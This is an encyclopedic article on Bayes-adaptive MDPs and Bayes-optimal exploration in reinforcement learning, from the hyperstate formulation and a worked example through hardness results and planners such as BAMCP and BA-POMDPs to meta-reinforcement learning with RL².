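# Bayes-adaptive MDPs and Bayes-optimal exploration in reinforcement learning

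## Planning over beliefs about an unknown environment

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) models an agent that has to act in an environment while still learning how that environment works. The model treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation, alongside physical facts such as its position, so the agent can plan for how its knowledge will change as well as where it will be. BAMDPs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn to act from rewards, although the idea began in control theory and statistics around 1960. An agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the solution to a BAMDP, explores exactly as much as expected reward justifies under its prior beliefs.

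### Markov decision processes and exploration

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice with five ingredients: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" marks the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value V(s) of the best policy, meaning its expected discounted reward from s onward, satisfies Bellman's equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′:

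V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) }

An agent that knows T and R can compute V and read off the best action, but one that does not know T faces a dilemma. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, illustrate it with two biased coins. A player has twenty flips to divide between the coins and wants as many heads as possible. The player can exploit by flipping the coin that has done better so far, or explore by flipping the other in case it is better than it looks, though each such flip may mean one fewer head. Many practical algorithms simply add randomness. An "ε-greedy" agent, for example, usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, object that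 such exploration has no direction because it ignores what the agent still needs to learn.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible environments before it has any evidence. After observing data, it uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior. It multiplies each environment's prior probability by the probability that this environment would have produced the data, then rescales the results to sum to one. The agent's current distribution is its belief. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose mean is α/(α + β). Each head adds one to α and each tail adds one to β. Beta(1,1) treats all values of this probability as equally likely, and a single head changes it to Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3.

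### From Bellman to Duff

Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba published the central idea in 1959. As Duff and Barto recount, they redefined the state as the physical state paired with an "information pattern" that summarizes what past experience implies about the dynamics. They then applied Bellman's method of dynamic programming to these pairs, solving the problem backwards from its last decision. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the name "dual control", in work that began to appear in 1960, because every control signal both steers a system and reveals something about it. J. J. Martin's 1967 book developed the Bayesian treatment of MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) still follows that formulation.

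When Duff (2002) wrote the doctoral thesis *Optimal learning*, it was already clear what a solution was, but not how to compute one. The thesis, from which later authors take the term "Bayes-adaptive MDP", concentrated on computation. It kept the full Bayesian model and approximated its solution with simulation and learned value functions, and the resulting policies outperformed simple heuristics.

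### Building the model

Ross and colleagues construct the BAMDP from an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and unknown transition probabilities. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) for each possible next state s′. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For example, if there are three possible next states and each count starts at 1, one transition to the first state changes the counts to 2, 1 and 1, and the agent's probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Larger initial counts represent a more confident prior, so the same observation changes the probabilities less. If each count started at 10, the first probability would rise only to 11/31, or about 0.35.

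The physical state and the table of counts together form a hyperstate, (s, φ). In an environment with two states and two actions, a hyperstate consists of the current state and four pairs of Beta parameters, one pair for each combination of state and action.

Two things happen when the agent takes action a in hyperstate (s, φ). First, the environment moves to some s′. The agent's probability for that move is the average of T(s, a, s′) over all the transition functions it considers possible, weighted by its belief, and for a Dirichlet distribution this average is a simple fraction:

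Pr(s′ | s, φ, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″)

The sum in the denominator runs over all next states s″. Second, the agent adds one to φ(s, a, s′) and leaves every other count alone, which gives a new table φ′. This second step involves no chance. The new hyperstate therefore depends only on the old one and the action, as the Markov assumption requires, and the agent knows all the probabilities. An unknown MDP has become a known MDP with many more states, and it has a Bellman equation of its own:

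V(s, φ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, φ, a) V(s′, φ′) }

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the equation for any form of belief, using Bayes' rule instead of counting to update it. If the rewards are also unknown, the agent adds a belief about them to the hyperstate and replaces R(s, a) with its expected value under the current belief.

A policy that attains the maximum in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, defines it equivalently as the policy with the highest expected return averaged over the agent's belief. It is the best policy for an environment drawn at random from the prior, but a different policy may be better for the agent's actual environment.

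All of the exploration comes from the φ′ on the right-hand side. If φ stood there instead, the equation would describe an agent that treats its current average probabilities as the truth and plans as though it will never learn anything more. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. Even if such an agent replans after every observation, it may never take a good course of action that looks bad at the outset, and so never collect the evidence in its favour. Duff and Barto credit this point to Cozzolino and colleagues (1965). With φ′ in place, the value of each action already includes the value of the better decisions that its outcome will make possible, so the designer doesn't need to add a bonus for curiosity. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, note that reducing uncertainty is valuable only for the future reward it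 may bring.

An example in *Beyond Markovian* (2025) shows why the belief has to be part of the state. An agent walks down a binary tree, can return to the root from any leaf, and looks for the single leaf that holds a reward. With ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, all equally likely. A deterministic policy that considers only the current node reaches the same leaf on every descent, so it finds the reward with probability 1/1,024. A policy that also tracks which leaves it has ruled out is certain to find the reward.

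In its usual form, the Dirichlet model treats each state-action pair independently, so an agent that encounters a slippery floor in one room learns nothing about the next room. Ross and colleagues note that most authors make this assumption for convenience. They also point out that the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, which is when an agent does most of its exploring.

### A three-step example

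A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the equation balances reward and information. At each of three steps, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.55, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. The prior over p is Beta(1,1), and rewards are not discounted. There is only one physical state, so the hyperstate consists of the belief about p and the number of steps left. The table gives the expected total reward from each choice if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

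| Steps left | Belief about p | Risky now | Safe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beta(1,1): no evidence | 1.725 | 1.658 |
| 2 | Beta(2,1): one success | 1.350 | 1.217 |
| 2 | Beta(1,1): no evidence | 1.108 | 1.100 |
| 2 | Beta(1,2): one failure | 0.883 | 1.100 |
| 1 | Beta(3,1): two successes | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| 1 | Beta(2,2): one of each | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | Beta(1,1): no evidence | 0.500 | 0.550 |

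Taking the safe action at all three steps earns 1.65. A certainty-equivalent agent does this because its estimate of the risky action's mean reward, 0.5, is below 0.55, and taking the safe action never changes that estimate. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the risky action first, for an expected reward of 0.5. If it succeeds, the mean of the agent's belief rises to 2/3, and the agent tries the risky action again for an expected reward of 2/3. The last step then has an expected reward of 0.75 if the second try succeeds, or 0.55 from the safe action if it fails. The expected reward for these two steps is 2/3 + 2/3(0.75) + 1/3(0.55) = 1.35. If the first try fails, the mean falls to 1/3, and the agent takes the safe action twice for 1.10. The total expected reward is 0.5 + ½(1.35) + ½(1.10) = 1.725.

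Compared with constant safe play, the first risky try lowers immediate reward by 0.05 and raises the expected reward of the next two steps by 0.125. All of that gain comes from the branch where the try succeeds, because the agent plays safe after a failure. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.80, a risky try would teach the agent just as much about p, but even two successes would raise the mean only to 0.75. No result could change the agent's next action, so the information would have no value and the agent would never seek it. The agent's choice also depends on the number of steps left. With no evidence, it prefers the risky action when three steps remain, barely prefers it when two remain, and prefers the safe action at the last step, when there is no later decision to improve.

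An agent that knew p from the start would take the risky action whenever p exceeded 0.55, and would average about 1.954 over the prior. Dimitrakakis uses the same kind of average as a general upper bound on the value of a Bayes-optimal policy. The gap of 0.229 comes from not knowing p at the start, and no learning strategy can remove it.

Good and bad luck have lasting effects. Suppose p is really 0.9. The first try will still fail one time in ten, and the Bayes-optimal agent will then play safe for both remaining steps, earning 1.10 where the risky action would have averaged 1.80. Safe play produces no evidence about p, so the mistaken belief goes uncorrected. After one failure the agent still assigns a probability of about 20% to p being above 0.55, but with two steps left, testing the risky action again has a lower expected total reward than playing safe. Bayesian theorems guarantee, under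 mild conditions, that beliefs converge on the truth as relevant data accumulate, but here the agent has a good reason, given its prior, to stop collecting those data.

### Why exact solutions are rare

The same backwards calculation works in principle for any BAMDP with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, but in practice it becomes too large to carry out. Counts can rise without limit, so a BAMDP has infinitely many hyperstates, and the number an agent can reach from its starting point grows steeply with each step of lookahead. With two actions and five states, each step can continue in ten ways, so ten steps produce 10^10 different sequences. Bellman called this "the problem of the expanding grid".

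Ross and colleagues and Duff both describe the number of hyperstates as growing exponentially with the horizon, which is correct for sequences of events. The number of distinct tables of counts grows only polynomially when the numbers of states and actions are fixed, because sequences containing the same transitions in a different order lead to the same table. With five states and two actions, however, a table has 50 entries and the polynomial's degree can be as high as 49, so the growth is still steep. Guez and colleagues tried merging equivalent sequences in BAMCP, their approximate planner, and found only a marginal improvement.

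One family of problems escapes. In a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, there is no physical state to keep track of, and the agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown payoffs. The joint belief about all the arms has a number of possible values that is exponential in the number of arms, so direct planning soon fails here as well. John Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can nevertheless compute one number for each arm separately and always play the arm with the highest. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, state the index as a ratio, maximized over all rules for when to stop playing the arm:

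index = (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping)

An uncertain arm can have an index above its average payoff because the agent can stop playing it if its payoffs turn out to be low. An arm that always pays 0.55 has an index of 0.55. Once a risky arm's index falls below 0.55, the agent never plays it again, because an arm's index changes only when the agent plays it.

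Gittins' theorem requires discounted reward over an unlimited horizon, statistically independent arms, and arms that stay frozen while the agent plays another. It doesn't cover the three-step example, which has a fixed horizon and no discounting. MDPs generally break the last two conditions, because an action moves the agent to a new state, which changes what every other action would do and what the agent would learn from it. Duff and Barto proposed treating the actions available in the current state as arms, with each "play" lasting until the agent next returns to that state. This gives a Gittins index, but only as an approximation to the original problem.

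### What the hardness theorems cover

The growth figures show that exhaustive enumeration fails, but they don't rule out other methods. Gittins found a way to solve the bandit case without enumeration. Ruling out every such shortcut requires a theorem about computational complexity, and the theorems that writers cite for BAMDPs concern several different classes of problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a fully known MDP is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average cost. Such problems can be solved in polynomial time, though probably not by highly parallel algorithms. They also proved that solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state and must infer it from observations, is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite. PSPACE-complete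 problems are among the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally expect them to need more than polynomial time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed that the infinite-horizon POMDP problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

An unknown MDP is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden part is the set of transition probabilities, which never changes. A special case can be easier than the general problem, so hardness results for POMDPs do not automatically apply to unknown MDPs. Wang and colleagues rely on hardness results of this kind when they write that there is no efficient way even to approximate the Bayes-optimal strategy with a guarantee.

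In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) prove a hardness theorem that applies more directly to BAMDPs. Their agent sees the physical state perfectly and knows that the true MDP is one of a finite list of candidates, which makes the problem a BAMDP whose prior covers finitely many models. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected value over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general. The proof encodes a guessing game as such a problem. In the game, one of several possible worlds is real, each question returns a partly random clue, and the player must name the real world after a fixed number of questions. Choosing the best sequence of questions was already known to be PSPACE-hard, so the difficulty comes from planning what information to gather.

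They applied this to conserving the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four management actions. With only two population states and four candidate models, a standard exact algorithm took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead, and a version adapted to problems where part of the state is visible took 107 seconds.

The PSPACE result applies to finite lists of models and does not extend to the Dirichlet model, in which the candidates form a continuum. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (Peron et al., 2017) makes this distinction and treats Duff's formulation as a separate case. The growth in hyperstates and long experience with slow algorithms are still evidence that planning with Dirichlet beliefs is difficult.

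Worst-case results also don't rule out easier instances. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, measure a BAMDP's complexity by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather enough information to eliminate the agent's uncertainty. Their exact planner uses this measure but is still intractable, so they group similar beliefs together to obtain a tractable approximation. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, relax the goal instead. They write that choosing an action whose value is within a small margin of the Bayes-optimal one at every step is still intractable. Efficient algorithms exist in many settings if the agent may miss that margin on a polynomial number of steps.

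## Approximate planners for visible and hidden states

Exact planning in a BAMDP is feasible only for tiny problems, so practical algorithms leave out part of the calculation. Some plan as if the agent's belief will never change, and add a separate mechanism to make the agent explore. Others account for how the belief will change, but either compute an approximate policy in advance or sample only some possible futures.

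### Shortcuts and their costs

Posterior sampling draws one MDP from the current belief, solves it as if it were the true one, and follows the resulting policy for a time before drawing again. It is also called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. The agent explores because parts of the environment it knows little about appear highly rewarding in some draws. Each draw is an ordinary MDP, so it is comparatively easy to solve. The method has strong guarantees on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start.

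When early rewards matter more than later ones, however, posterior sampling can do badly. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, imagine an agent x steps from each end of a corridor, with a reward equally likely to be at either end. If the agent draws a new model at every step, it moves left or right at random and takes x² steps on average to reach an end, or 100 steps when x is 10. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps going in one direction and reaches an end in 10 steps. Keeping each draw for a whole episode stops the wandering, but the agent still ignores how far away each end is. If it starts one step from the left end of a very long corridor, it should check that end first. Instead, it heads for the far end half the time, which halves its expected discounted reward.

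Posterior sampling loses much more reward when mistakes carry large penalties. In another of their examples, a gamble either pays 1 or brings a large loss, and declining it pays 0. If the loss is 100 and the two cases are equally likely, a posterior-sampling agent draws the good case and accepts half the time, so its expected reward is −24.75. A Bayes-optimal agent averages over both cases and declines.

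Exploration bonuses are another shortcut. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng's Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) algorithm, published in 2009, plans in the average model, as a certainty-equivalent agent does, but adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for each state and action. The total count for that state and action, including the prior's counts, is n, and β is a constant the designer chooses. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, and BEB has a performance guarantee that takes effect after a polynomial number of steps.

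BEB rewards uncertainty whether or not resolving it could affect a decision. In the three-step example with a safe reward of 0.80, information about the risky action has no value, but that action still gets a bonus of β/3, and the agent chooses it for any β above 0.9. Guez and colleagues found that BEB needed a different β for each of their test problems. They also point out that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

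*An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) introduces BEETLE, an algorithm that plans before the agent starts and accounts for how the agent's belief will change. BEETLE uses the fact that the expected reward of any fixed contingency plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. For instance, if the risky action succeeds with probability p, the best plan in the three-step example is worth 1.10 + 0.45p + 0.45p² + p³. Averaging this over the Beta(1,1) prior gives 1.725, as before. An agent can therefore store one polynomial for each promising plan and follow the plan whose average is highest under its current belief.

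Each step of lookahead can multiply the number of terms in a polynomial by the number of states, so BEETLE approximates every polynomial with a fixed set of simpler functions. It also optimizes the policy only at a sample of beliefs. Poupart and colleagues tested it on Chain, a five-state task in which an action has the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. An agent that knew the true model would earn 3,677 over 1,000 steps. BEETLE earned 3,650 when this error rate was the only unknown, and 3,648 when each action had its own unknown rate. With all 40 transition parameters unknown, it earned only 1,754, while an agent that simply exploited its average model earned 3,078. Poupart and colleagues attribute the failure to how hard it is to compute a policy in advance that suits every possible model.

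### Searching forward with BAMCP

Planning while the agent acts reduces this difficulty, because the planner need only consider futures that can follow from the current belief. Sparse sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng designed for known MDPs, builds a tree of possible futures from a few sampled outcomes of each action. Wang and colleagues adapted it to BAMDPs in 2005. Their planner applies Bayes' rule throughout the tree, which is slow for all but the simplest priors. BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), the planner of Guez and colleagues, avoids these updates. The root of its tree is the agent's current hyperstate, and it runs many simulations, each with four steps:

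1. Draw one MDP from the agent's current belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, take the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. Draw the next state from the sampled MDP.
3. On reaching a new node, add it to the tree and estimate its value with a rollout, in which a simple policy continues in the same sampled MDP until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
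4. Use the resulting return to update the average for every action taken on the way down.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then observes what happens, updates its belief and searches again. The rule in the second step, known as UCT, has a square-root term that is large for rarely tried actions, so the search keeps returning to them while concentrating on promising ones. In the experiments, the rollout policy acted at random half the time and otherwise took the action that looked best based on the agent's real experience.

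The planner never updates its belief during a simulation, yet the beliefs deeper in the tree are correct. In the three-step example, each simulation draws a value of p from Beta(1,1), and the risky action then succeeds with probability p. A simulation with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely to reach the "one success" node as one with p = 0.1, so high values of p are more common among the simulations that reach it. The values of p in these simulations follow exactly a Beta(2,1) distribution. A second risky try from this node therefore succeeds two-thirds of the time, as it would if the planner had applied Bayes' rule.

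Guez and colleagues prove the general result, their Lemma 1, by induction. Suppose that the models reaching the node for history h follow the correct posterior. A model then passes through action a to next state s′ in proportion to

P(model | h) × T(s, a, s′)

where T comes from that model. This is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after the same observation. The proof requires that the choice of action at a node not depend on the model drawn for the current simulation. If the search could look at p before choosing, it would take the risky action mainly when p was high, and the sample would no longer match the posterior.

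This technique, called root sampling, came from POMCP, a planner for POMDPs with known probabilities. Guez and colleagues added lazy sampling, which draws a transition probability only when a simulation needs it. This made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. Lazy sampling was necessary in their largest test, an infinite grid in which each row and column had its own unknown tendency to contain rewards, because a complete sample would have infinitely many parameters. BAMCP collected more reward there when it had more time to plan, and less when they gave it a prior with the row and column parameters swapped.

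With a suitable c, BAMCP's estimate at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, up to a small error from cutting simulations short. The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy after any given finite number of simulations. If the best plan lies in a part of the tree where most returns are low, UCT can undersample that part for a long time.

Bandit problems allow a direct check because Gittins indices give the exact answer. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an arm that paid 1 with unknown probability, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the belief about the arm is Beta(17,19), its Gittins index is 0.5044, so it is the better choice, but an agent that compares means would reject it because its mean is only 0.472. BAMCP converges to the correct choice, but slowly, because the two options have almost equal long-run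 values of 10.088 and 10.084.

"Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search" (2012) also compared BAMCP with SBOSS, BFS3 and BEB. SBOSS draws several models and combines them optimistically. BFS3 uses sparse sampling and keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each node. The table shows the average total reward with the best parameters found for each planner in each problem.

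| Planner | Double-loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Dearden's Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| BEB | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

The differences are small in Double-loop, which has nine states, and large in Dearden's Maze, where the agent must collect flags and carry them to a goal before it earns any reward. BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until its tree reaches the depth of the solution, even if one simulation solves the maze. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation raises the averages along its path, so the search returns to that path.

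In 2014, Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with posterior sampling, using data on 8,124 real mushrooms. Each agent saw a mushroom's attributes and chose either to eat it, for a reward of 5 if it was edible and −15 if it was poisonous, or to ignore it for 0. About 52% were edible, so eating a random mushroom would lose 4.6 on average. Both agents used the same general-purpose statistical model, which had not generated the data. BAMCP earned a positive return even with no initial examples. Posterior sampling did worse, even when both agents started with 15 labelled mushrooms. Guez and colleagues suspect it was too optimistic about unfamiliar mushrooms.

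### Hidden states and hidden counts

All of these planners rely on the agent seeing its physical state. An agent that is unsure which state it was in doesn't know which transition count to increase. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau proposed the Bayes-adaptive POMDP (BA-POMDP) for this case in 2007, and *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) develops it in full. In this model, the counts are hidden variables, like the state.

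A hyperstate is now (s, φ, ψ), where φ holds the transition counts and ψ(s, a, z) counts how often the agent has observed z on arriving in state s after action a. The agent's belief is a set of weights on possible hyperstates. When it takes action a and observes z, each hyperstate (s, φ, ψ) passes weight to a successor for every possible next state s′. The weight passed on is the old weight multiplied by two fractions:

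φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″) × ψ(s′, a, z) / Σ ψ(s′, a, z′)

The first fraction is the expected probability of the move, and the second is the expected probability of the observation. The agent adds one to the matching counts in each successor, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

In the Tiger problem, a small example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen, though its hearing is unreliable. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the agent began with counts of 5 correct and 3 incorrect observations for each position of the tiger, which gave an expected accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy was 85%. Suppose the agent thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, then hears it on the left. The agent now gives weight 0.625 to the tiger being on the left and the observation being correct, in which case the expected accuracy for that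 side rises to 6/9. It gives weight 0.375 to the tiger being on the right and the observation being wrong, in which case the expected accuracy for that side falls to 5/9. A run of identical observations makes an accurate sensor more likely, so the agent can learn about its hearing without seeing the tiger.

The belief can split again at every step, because each possible sequence of states may lead to different counts. After t steps it has up to |S|^(t+1) components, where |S| is the number of states. With two states and ten steps, that is 2,048. The counts also grow without limit, but adding one to a large count barely changes a probability. Ross and colleagues prove that capping the counts loses only a bounded amount of value, and that a high enough cap makes the loss as small as desired. The caps that guarantee this are very high. In a problem with two states, two observations, rewards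 between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a cap of about 100,000 per state and action to guarantee a loss of at most 2, when the highest possible value is 10. The capped model is finite but usually still too large to solve.

In their experiments, Ross and colleagues instead kept only a few weighted hyperstates, called particles, and searched two or three steps ahead. In Tiger, two well-chosen particles gave better results than 64 random ones, and it made little difference whether they kept the most probable particles or those that best preserved the estimated value of the belief. Preserving value worked better when a robot had to follow a person whose habits it didn't know, while keeping the most probable particles worked better in RockSample.

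RockSample also shows how much a confident but wrong prior can hurt performance. A robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one, and it can check rocks with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. With a broad prior over the sensor's accuracy, the robot took about 50 episodes to perform as well as one that knew the true model. Ross and colleagues also gave it a prior equivalent to 16 correct readings and one error at every distance. The robot then overestimated the sensor's accuracy, earned little at first and took about 80 episodes to become nearly optimal.

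### Recent planners

Some recent algorithms still plan with a fixed belief. Like BEB, EUBRL (Ma and Lee, 2025) plans in the average model. BEB adds its bonus to an estimated reward that may be unreliable, whereas EUBRL replaces the estimate r with a weighted average, (1 − u)r + uE, where E measures the agent's uncertainty about a state and action, and u is E divided by its maximum. When the agent knows little, it mostly seeks out states and actions it is uncertain about, and as it learns, it relies more on estimated reward.

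Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, EUBRL's regret over a long run is within logarithmic factors of the best worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve. Low regret is a different goal from Bayes-optimality, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for its actual environment, and a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring before it finds that policy. The guarantee depends on the prior. In a two-armed bandit that Ma and Lee construct, a confidently wrong prior leaves EUBRL with too little uncertainty to explore, so it is likely to keep choosing the worse arm.

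On Chain, EUBRL averaged 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,430 for BEB, 3,158 for posterior sampling and 1,754 for BEETLE. The scores for posterior sampling and BEETLE match those in the 2006 BEETLE paper. VBRB, a 2010 method whose bonus depends on the variance of the belief, scored 3,465, so Chain no longer separates the best methods, though larger problems do. In DeepSea, a grid where the agent must make many correct moves in a row to reach the main reward, posterior sampling scaled poorly as the grid grew. When DeepSea's transitions and rewards were random, a more exploratory version of EUBRL solved it in every run.

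*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP's tree search to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "reach A, then B, then C" or "never enter D". Whether the agent has completed such a task depends on its history as well as its current position, so Hau and Abate add a third component to the hyperstate that records progress through the task.

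On a slippery 10×10 grid, their planner completed a three-stage task 99.81% of the time after 75 training episodes. Ordinary BAMCP, which doesn't track progress, succeeded 7.84% of the time after the same training. A similar method that learns without a model of the environment reached 99.50% but needed 125 episodes, so the main advantage of Bayesian planning here was faster learning. It also depended on extra rewards for intermediate progress, without which the planner succeeded only 5.67% of the time after 75 episodes. Hau and Abate then tested a cautious version that rejects an action if the learned model predicts too high a risk of breaking a rule on the next step. It reduced violations during training from 21.5 to 18.7, about 13%, although the error ranges of the two averages overlap.

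Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset, without acting in the real environment. Many models can fit the same data but disagree elsewhere, so the method starts with several neural networks trained to predict transitions and rewards, all weighted equally. As a simulated trajectory unfolds, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the networks that predict it best. The planner also subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the networks disagree, since all of them may be wrong in places the data don't cover.

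The states and actions are continuous, so a tree cannot list every possibility. The planner starts with a few branches at each node and adds more as visits accumulate. Root sampling fails under this rule because the rule affects which next states a simulation reaches, so models no longer reach a node in proportion to their posterior probability. Chen and colleagues therefore update the belief inside the tree, which takes little compute when the belief consists of only a few weights. They then use the search to train a policy network, so the trained agent can act without searching.

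On twelve simulated locomotion tasks, their method averaged a normalized score of 80.25, compared with 76.50 for the next best method in their main comparison. They also tested it in a simulator of a tokamak, a type of nuclear fusion reactor, where the agent had to make quantities such as temperature follow a target. The method they built on had an average return of −70.98, where values closer to zero are better. Adding belief updates improved the return to −28.03, and then adding tree search improved it to −20.61.

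## Meta-reinforcement learning as an approximation to Bayes-optimal exploration

Most of the planners described so far need an explicit prior and a way to update it, whereas meta-reinforcement learning needs only example tasks. It trains an agent on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that the agent learns how to learn a new one. The agent is usually a recurrent neural network, which remembers by passing a set of numbers from each step to the next. Training such an agent to maximize average reward is the same optimization problem as finding a Bayes-optimal policy.

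### The shared objective

Each round of training draws an MDP M from a distribution p(M), runs the policy π in it, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Over many rounds, training pushes up the average

J(π) = Σ p(M) × (expected return of π in M)

where the sum runs over all the MDPs in the distribution. A Bayesian with the prior p(M) would score every policy by the same formula, as *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) shows by setting the two problems side by side. The training distribution therefore acts as the prior, even if the designer never thinks of it as one.

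Suppose a designer trains a network on the earlier three-step example, drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each new task. As in BAMCP's simulations, when the first risky try succeeds, a second succeeds two-thirds of the time. The training data therefore contain the frequencies that a Beta(2,1) posterior predicts, even though the network never calculates that posterior. If training finds the policy with the highest expected return across tasks, that policy will be Bayes-optimal.

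*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument. After a particular history, an agent sees each possible next observation with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule predicts, because tasks that often produce this history account for more of the runs that contain it.

The network's memory must hold the same information as the belief would. For a coin of unknown bias, that is the number of heads and the number of tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict ten flips of such coins, then plotted its memory states. The states formed a lattice much like the theoretical one, in which "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to the same point. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it learns about a new coin only through changes in its memory.

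What the network learns also depends on the training objective. If the designer knows the best policy for each training task and trains the network to predict that policy's actions, the network learns posterior sampling. In the three-step example, it would take the risky action first with probability 0.45, the chance that p exceeds 0.55. Only training to maximize reward leads to the Bayes-optimal choice, which is to always take the risky action first.

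For the equivalence to hold, the network must also have enough memory to distinguish all histories that require different behaviour. It must start every task in the same memory state and keep its memory until the task ends, even if the task contains several episodes. Finally, training must reach the best possible policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". In the worst case, every history needs its own memory state, and the number of cases the network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the task.

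### RL² and the difficulty of discovering exploration

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced agents of this kind. At every step, their recurrent network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. It keeps its memory across the episodes of one task and clears it before the next task. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights, and the trained network learns quickly within each new task.

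Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose arms had success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows average total reward for some of their settings.

| Pulls | Arms | RL² | Gittins index | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 401.6 | 405.8 | 402.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 427.2 |

RL² can beat the Gittins index over 10 pulls because Gittins' theorem doesn't cover a fixed number of pulls, and Duan and colleagues could only approximate the index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell well short of the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins agent, and it then performed as well as that agent. The network therefore had enough memory for a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

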